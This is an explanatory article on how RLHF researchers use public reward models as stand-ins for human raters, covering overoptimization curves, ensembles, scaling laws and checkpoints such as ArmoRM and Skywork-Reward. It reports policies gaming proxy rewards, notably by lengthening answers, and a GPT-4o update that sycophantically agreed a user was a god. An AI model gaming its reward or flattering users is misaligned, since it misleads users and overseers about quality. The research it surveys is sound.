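# Public reward models used as the gold standard in RLHF research

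## Reward models and why researchers need a substitute for human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The method usually depends on a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how well people would like the response. Human judgements cost too much for the experiments that researchers want to run, so in much of their work on RLHF they replace human raters with a reward model, often one that anyone can download, and treat its scores as the truth.

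### Preference pairs and the reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores.

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered only "Jacob Zuma".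 Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the rater cared about the correct name, the fuller answer or the polite warning.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. They fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

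$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that 82 raters in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log P$ over all the pairs. The loss for this pair is 0.20 if the label favours Ramaphosa and 1.70 if it favours Zuma, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. This happens whether the label came from a careful person, a tired one or a machine.

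The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82 per cent. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores of two reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how accurate a reward model can be when measured against their judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and fitted reward models to them. On summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training, the larger model agreed with the raters 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9 per cent).

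### Optimizing the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but the responses that come out of the procedure do, and researchers measure how far they have moved by the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under that policy than under the original one. It is zero when the two behave identically. For best-of-n a formula gives it directly,

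$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Large increases in n therefore buy small increases in KL divergence.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the score, so that the policy in fact maximizes

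$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most likely to mean something.

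Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each response's score with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much training has raised that response's probability. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The pairs still need labels, which come from a reward model or another language model in studies without human raters.

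### Overoptimization

A reward model is an estimate made from limited data, and optimizing a policy against it favors outputs that it scores too highly. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies against one reward model with varying amounts of optimization and had people compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

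Overoptimization occurs when raising a proxy score further no longer improves quality, or even lowers it. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the proxy score no longer tracks quality.

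Answer length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a policy on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reward rose with it. They then sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared only answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained. On a dataset of technical questions, 53 per cent remained, so the effect depends considerably on the data. They also replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers beat the starting model's in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward.

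Those last two figures come from language models acting as judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favour length. Longer answers are also not obviously worse. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator for RLHF experiments, gives the example of a question about the five most common causes of stress. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence that named work, money, relationships, health and family. Afterwards, it wrote a numbered list with an explanation under each item. Some readers will want the list, and the crowdworkers in that study tended to prefer longer answers. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still puts style, especially length, first among the ways policies exploit a reward. But to find where useful detail becomes padding in a particular experiment, a researcher needs to measure quality at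 many points during optimization, using something other than the score being optimized.

### What human labels cost

Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents a comparison. A win rate from 805 comparisons has a standard error of roughly 1.8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two similar training methods. Reducing the error to half a percentage point takes about 10,000 comparisons, which would cost about $3,000 for one model at one point in its training.

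Researchers studying overoptimization need to evaluate the policy at many points in training. A modest design with five training methods, four strengths of KL penalty, three random seeds and 30 saved snapshots of the policy per run produces 1,800 snapshots. Having human raters evaluate them all would cost about $436,000 at the coarse setting and $5.4 million at the finer one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) say they worked without human raters because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

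Best-of-n sampling requires even more ratings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, 12.5 million in all. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Paying people 30 cents to judge each answer once would have cost $3.75 million, and the work would have taken too long to be practical. Raters spent thousands of hours on even the much smaller training set of Stiennon and colleagues.

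Machine labels have meanwhile become very cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost 6 cents from a language model and 67 cents from a human. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated about one cent for a synthetic preference pair on helpfulness and $1.30 for a human one. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since the newer one includes the cost of generating the conversation and takes its human price from a 2022 crowdwork project, but both suggest that a university group can afford machine labels much more easily than human ones.

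Besides saving money, a reward model with fixed weights can give the same answer the same score every time, in any laboratory that has a copy. A human rater's judgments vary from day to day, and next year's panel will consist of different people. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly because a commercial model might change during the study.

### The substitutes and what depends on them

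Researchers commonly replace human raters with one of three kinds of model. The first is a private reward model, such as the one Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI, which the company had trained on human preferences and outsiders could not download. The second is a public checkpoint, a trained reward model whose weights anyone can download. Coste and colleagues used the one released with AlpacaFarm. ArmoRM and the Skywork-Reward series are newer choices, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced the second generation of that series. The third is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to choose the better of two responses.

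A gold reward model is a reward model that an experiment treats as the true measure of quality. It can label the preference pairs used in training or score the finished policies, and in many studies it does both. The policy trains against a proxy reward model, which is usually fitted to the gold model's labels.

Dubois and colleagues are unusual in having run the same experiments with people and with a substitute, in their case LLM judges. They ranked eleven methods and models both ways, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. They got that figure with a carefully built pool of 13 simulated raters, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. They had also tried a single GPT-4 prompt, which was a good substitute by the usual standard because it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

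The policies improved under optimization and then got worse with both human raters and the simulated pool, but they only improved when the single GPT-4 prompt was both labeller and scorer. A researcher without human data for comparison would have reported that these methods can safely run much longer than they can, which Dubois and colleagues call a "false conclusion". Best-of-n with 1,024 samples also scored far above PPO under the single prompt, whereas people preferred PPO. The probable cause is that GPT-4's labels varied much less than human labels do, so the proxy reward model fitted to them had fewer errors for the policies to exploit. A test of how often GPT-4 and humans agree on individual pairs does not detect this problem.

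Few studies have a version with human raters to check against, so if the substitute is wrong, it is unclear which published findings are also wrong. These findings are mostly comparisons and curves, for example that one training method overoptimizes less than another, or that a larger proxy reward model delays the decline.

A faulty reward model does different harm in a deployed chatbot than in a research paper. In a chatbot, the fault reaches users. Lambert recalls the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic; when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it agreed. People could see that something had gone wrong, and the developer could withdraw the update. The policies in a research paper usually have no users, and only the paper's claims outlast the study. If the gold reward model overrates long answers, a method that keeps answers short will lose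 to one that lets them get longer, and other groups may adopt the winner without reading its answers. The same bias might do no damage to a study in which all the methods produce answers of equal length, even though a chatbot trained on that reward model would be tiresome to use.

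## How an experiment with a gold reward model works

Most experiments with a gold reward model follow the design that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. The gold model provides both the labels and the scores, and the policy is optimized against a smaller proxy. Later groups used other models but kept this arrangement.

### Making the labels

The gold reward model in the 2022 study had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. The policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated two responses to each prompt. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred, so the experiment used no new human preferences. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 pairs this way. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

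The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. Human preferences are probably too complicated for any reward model to capture fully, and a small model has a similar difficulty learning from a large one.

The labels were deterministic, so the response with the higher gold score always won. A pair scored 1.01 and 1.00 got the same label as a pair scored 3 and 0, although under the Bradley–Terry formula raters would split almost evenly on the first pair and choose the higher-scoring response 95 per cent of the time on the second. People are much less consistent than this fixed rule. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but returned to the rule because the results were noisier.

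### Optimizing and scoring

Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs. The gold model scored the responses at many points along the way, but its scores did not affect the optimization.

For best-of-n there is a shortcut that avoids drawing new samples for every value of n. The researchers draw a large pool of N answers once, rank them by proxy score, and compute the average gold score of the winner over every possible subset of size n. If $g_i$ is the gold score of the answer ranked $i$-th from the bottom, that average is

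$$R_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i .$$

In a pool of three answers, listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the gold scores might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. With n = 1, the average gold score is 0.30. With n = 2, there are three possible pairs. The 0.6 answer has the higher proxy score in one pair and the 0.2 answer has it in the other two, so the average gold score of the winners is 0.33. With n = 3, the 0.2 answer always wins. As n grows, the average proxy score of the winner keeps rising while the average gold score rises and then falls, which is overoptimization.

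After the experiments, Gao and colleagues put the scores on a common scale. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and they divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. They also rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible, because training on all-or-nothing labels had left the proxies badly calibrated.

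They then plotted the gold score against the distance the policy had moved, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence with the usual formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response, so it is small when no single response is likely. For n = 1,400, the formula is within 0.01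 of the true value if no response has a probability above 1 in 400 million. Long answers usually meet that condition, but a prompt with an obvious two-word answer may not, and in that case the horizontal axis overstates how far the policy has moved.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold scores, one for each method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

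The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both come from fitting the curve to data separately for each method.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, invented values of a convenient size, the best-of-n curve has slope $1-0.4d$, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400 by the usual formula, and the gold score there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. In general the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is its position.)

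Past the peak, the gold score declines slowly, and observing the decline takes many samples. In this example the score is 1.22 at n = 12,500 and 1.16 at n = 60,000, and a drop of a few hundredths is hard to detect without many measurements. The score would return to the starting policy's level only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples per prompt.

The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. The coefficients used above would put that peak at a KL divergence of nearly 3,000, so the RL curve needs its own. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. This resembles what Gao and colleagues saw. PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it, and reached a somewhat higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different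 methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the prediction held. The RL formula must be wrong near the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

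Gao and colleagues used the curves to compare experimental conditions. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B policy, though both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score, so it helped no more than stopping early would have. They warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

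Gao and colleagues also interpret α and β. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of a normally distributed gold score and independent, normally distributed noise. If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, responses chosen for a proxy score 3 points above the mean will average only 2 points above the mean in gold score, because noise accounts for the other point. In this model the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so there must have been another kind of error. Gao and colleagues think that the proxies wrongly scored responses unlike any in their training data, and that β mostly measures this effect, while the noise lowers α.

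### What the design leaves out

In real RLHF, a policy can go wrong because the reward model doesn't match the labels or because the labels don't match what people want. The synthetic design contains only the first kind of failure, because its labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

In one example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scores a wrong answer above a right one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", they list the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected from n samples. At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which received an appropriately low gold score of −0.34. But at n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes letting water damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. A plot of this question alone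 would show the policy getting worse and then recovering. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions are much noisier than the averages in their plots. Averaging will cancel out such mistakes if they are random, but not if the gold model makes the same kind of mistake on many prompts.

They also say that the setup might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. They do not elaborate, but their gold model, proxies and policies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so a proxy may learn to imitate the gold model more easily than it would learn to imitate people. In that case, the experiment understates overoptimization. And if the gold model and the proxy both overrate the same sort of answer, a policy can exploit that weakness while both scores rise.

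The results also come almost entirely from one set of prompts, though Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves on WebGPT. They judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Testing a remedy: ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with models that anyone could download. Their gold model, the AlpacaFarm checkpoint, had 7 billion parameters. The proxies, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy, with 1.4 billion, came from Pythia, a family of open language models. Coste and colleagues reproduced the general shape of the earlier curves, which suggests that the rise and fall is not specific to OpenAI's models.

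In one of their two datasets, they flipped 25 per cent of the gold labels, as the AlpacaFarm simulator does. This noise imitated human disagreement and also made overoptimization easier to observe in best-of-n. Without it, they found it difficult to observe any overoptimization there within their limit of 12,500 samples per prompt.

Their purpose was to test a remedy. They trained five proxies on the same labels, differing only in random seed, and combined the scores $r_1,\dots,r_5$ in one of three ways: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

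$$r(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big).$$

If only one proxy overrates a strange answer, the answer gains little under the minimum or the penalty, but under the mean, one large error can still give it the highest score.

With best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single proxy's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

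These large effects were the same across several proxy sizes and amounts of data, but they were all measured by the score of one gold model. Coste and colleagues also report win rates as a measure of quality, with the cautious ensembles winning about 58 per cent of best-of-n comparisons under noisy labels, but they decide each comparison by gold score. The sample answers are the only evidence from outside the gold model, and they are mixed. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single proxy repeated itself at length. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty repeated itself less, but it placed Seattle–Tacoma airport, which is a short drive south of the city, about 70 miles to the east.

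An ensemble of this kind also protects only against errors that its members don't share. All five proxies learn from the same labels, so they all pick up any consistent preference in the gold model.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues describe the design as widely used and apply it with a 13B gold model and a 7B proxy. They also trained policies on real human preference data and had people help GPT-4 judge the answers, since its judgments alone were affected by the order of the answers. Their method beat ordinary PPO on 75 per cent of summaries and lost on 18 per cent; on dialogues it won 31 per cent and lost 20 per cent, with the rest tied. This second experiment gives their claim some support that does not depend on the gold model.

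In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used the public checkpoint Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as both labeller and scorer. They chose it because it ranked highest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, with a proof in a simplified model and an experiment in the 2022 style. According to their law, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

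$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the optimization budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the researcher allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

The proof treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It bounds the gain in two ways. First, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K from one that knows nothing about the scores can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average. Together these give

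$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this ceiling.

With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise the limit by 37 per cent. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

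Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public checkpoint, as the gold model. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The gold model labelled the responses in pairs, with 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3 proxy reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

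For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation among ten trained proxies ($R^2=0.992$). The data rule out a curve in $\sqrt{M}$, which explained 80.3 per cent, and a straight line in $M$, which explained 57.1 per cent, but not plain $\log M$, which explained 99.0 per cent. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better than $\log M$ by a small but statistically significant margin. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed a third of them, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent of the variation, and $\log M$ fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. It is well established in this setup that gains grow very slowly with data, but the exact form of the law rests more on the proof than on the measurements.

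The proof assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but the scores were somewhat skewed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. They also did not train any policy. They tested best-of-n and a calculation that reweights the sampled responses in favour of high proxy scores, which is an idealized version of RL with a KL penalty. They suggest trying policy training and human preferences next.

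### What the gold model defines

A plot from one of these studies appears to measure quality against effort, but nearly everything on it except effort depends on the gold model by construction. Effort is largely independent of the gold model because n is a count and KL divergence is calculated from the probabilities that two policies assign to the same text.

The vertical axis depends most clearly on the gold model, since its values are gold scores. When researchers divide the scores by their standard deviation, the unit comes from the gold model too. Percentage gains also depend on where researchers put the zero. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is a gain of 30 per cent, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be 15 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues report raw gold scores that improve from −8.62 to −7.28, for which a percentage would mean little. Their main results are win rates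 against reference answers, which avoid this problem, but the gold model still determines which answer wins.

The peak is the point after which the gold score falls. Researchers take it as the point to stop optimizing, but with a different scorer the peak could be elsewhere, or there could be no peak at all, as in AlpacaFarm when the scorer was a single GPT-4 prompt. Finding the peak also requires gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues, for example, use gold scores to pick the best n for each proxy.

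The usual measure of how badly a policy has exploited its proxy is the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. Both scores depend on the gold model, because the proxy learned from gold labels. In the 2022 study, the gold model's probabilities also set the scale of the proxy's scores. A small gap means that the proxy imitates the gold model well on the responses the policy now writes, but both models can still differ greatly from human opinion.

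The proxy's accuracy is also relative to the gold model. Ackermann and colleagues define it as the share of response pairs that the proxy and the gold model put in the same order. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same definition and measures accuracy every 50 steps during training. This accuracy doesn't establish how often the proxy agrees with people. If a proxy agrees with the gold model on 75 per cent of pairs, and the gold model agrees with people on 80 per cent, the proxy may agree with people on anything from 55 to 95 per cent, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap.

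Comparing methods is somewhat safer than relying on absolute gold scores, because an error that adds the same amount to every policy's score cancels out. The ranking still depends on the gold model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) acknowledge this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they call their main result conditional on a learned 32B evaluator. That evaluator agreed with 79 per cent of labels derived from Reddit votes.

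## Which studies treat public checkpoints as ground truth

Published experiments have used ArmoRM, the Skywork-Reward series and Nvidia's Nemotron reward models as gold reward models. They were trained on different preference data, and outsiders can check more about some of them than others.

### The checkpoints

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. They work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and they wanted a reward model whose reasons people could inspect. ArmoRM first predicts 19 separate ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and the readability of code. A small gating network then reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count, so that safety can weigh heavily for a dangerous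 request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big),$$

where the $r_i$ are the ratings and the $g_i$ are weights that add up to 1. The subtracted term is a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the corrected rating uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of rated answers.

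ArmoRM has the architecture of Meta's Llama-3 8B, but its weights come from an earlier Bradley–Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the new layers on top, using ratings from eight datasets and, for the gating network, preference pairs from ten, all open. The largest source of ratings was UltraFeedback, with 240,000 examples scored by GPT-4. HelpSteer supplied 35,000, scored by 200 annotators in the United States. A study that uses ArmoRM in place of people therefore relies partly on GPT-4's judgments.

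Skywork AI released its first Skywork-Reward models in 2024, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-2-27B. It trained both on about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets and published the selection. According to Zhilin Wang (2025), in the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Lambert later found that some of the training data overlapped with RewardBench, which a Skywork model had topped. Skywork AI then removed the examples that shared long runs of words with the benchmark and issued version 0.2.

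The second generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, has eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part, while language models and reward models filtered the rest. Zhilin Wang reported that, as of July 2025, Skywork AI had not released these data and had no plans to.

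Without the training data, Wang tested indirectly whether it contained benchmark material. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another benchmark, tell the model being judged to repeat its answer letter five times. Deleting that instruction and the repeated letters does not change which answer is right, but it lowered the accuracy of four Skywork models by about 5 points each. The accuracy of an experimental 8B model, which had also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, fell from 80.5 to 66.9 per cent. The set has only 154 questions, so the experimental model's extra drop amounts to about a dozen of them. Wang, who is also first author on the HelpSteer papers behind some competing reward models, calls the evidence suggestive but not definitive.

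Nvidia's Nemotron reward models are larger. One has 340 billion parameters, and others build on 70B Llama models. The HelpSteer2 data used to train the 340B model and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B are open. A later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains more than 40,000 human-annotated samples under a licence that permits reuse.

The scores below come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 team. RewardBench is the usual leaderboard, and PPE Preference measures how often a reward model picks the answer a person preferred.

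| Checkpoint | Maker | Base model | Preference data | Data released? | RewardBench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Illinois and Wisconsin–Madison | Llama-3 8B | Ratings from 8 datasets, pairs from 10 | Yes | 90.4 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork AI | Llama-3.1 8B | About 80,000 selected pairs | Yes | 93.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Nvidia | Llama-3.1 70B | HelpSteer2 | Yes | 93.9 | 64.2 |
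| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork AI | Llama-3.1 8B | 26 million selected pairs | Not as of July 2025 | 96.4 | 77.3 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on PPE Preference, so the first three checkpoints predict individual human choices rather poorly. Disagreement between people explains some of the shortfall, but the V2 model's score of 77.3 per cent suggests that much of it was avoidable, unless the model's unpublished training data included test pairs.

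### Why authors choose them

Authors who explain their choice of reward model usually cite a leaderboard. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, chose Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B because it was top-ranked on RewardBench, and Ackermann and colleagues gave a similar reason for choosing version 0.2. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, simply called ArmoRM a high-quality reward model.

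A high benchmark rank is weak evidence that a checkpoint can replace human raters. Skywork-Reward-V2 compared 31 open reward models and found that, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same.

The models on the leaderboard are also less varied than their number suggests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. A researcher who replaces one highly ranked gold model with another may therefore be using a very similar model.

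### What the gold model does in a study

Many studies, including those by Ackermann et al. and Aouad et al., use the same checkpoint both to label the training data and to score the results. A training method therefore does well if it recovers the checkpoint's preferences from those labels.

Skywork AI used a gold reward model only to check labels when it built the V2 dataset. It trained this model in-house, on human-verified pairs alone, to approximate true human preferences. It kept a pair collected from the internet if the pair's existing label agreed with the gold model and with either a group of LLM judges or the best reward model so far. About 5 million pairs entered the dataset this way. Skywork AI then tested the finished reward models on benchmarks whose labels came from sources other than the gold model.

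In one experiment, Razin and colleagues optimized several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies against each of four public reward models trained by other groups, and used ArmoRM only to score the results. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest-ranked of the four on RewardBench, produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in ArmoRM's. Razin and colleagues attribute this to RM-Gemma-2B's low accuracy.

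Here too, accuracy means agreement with the gold model, so ArmoRM also serves as the reference for judging other reward models. ArmoRM is 100 per cent accurate by definition, and a reward model that agreed with people more often than ArmoRM does would score lower.

Reward models can also stand in for users with different tastes. *PersonalLLM* (2024), a benchmark for adapting answers to individual users, simulates each user with a different weighted mixture of public reward models. The simulated users disagree with each other, but if all the component models overrate long answers, every simulated user will too.

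### Razin and colleagues: accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues asked why a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Their answer is that accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, whereas policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure the spread by the reward variance,

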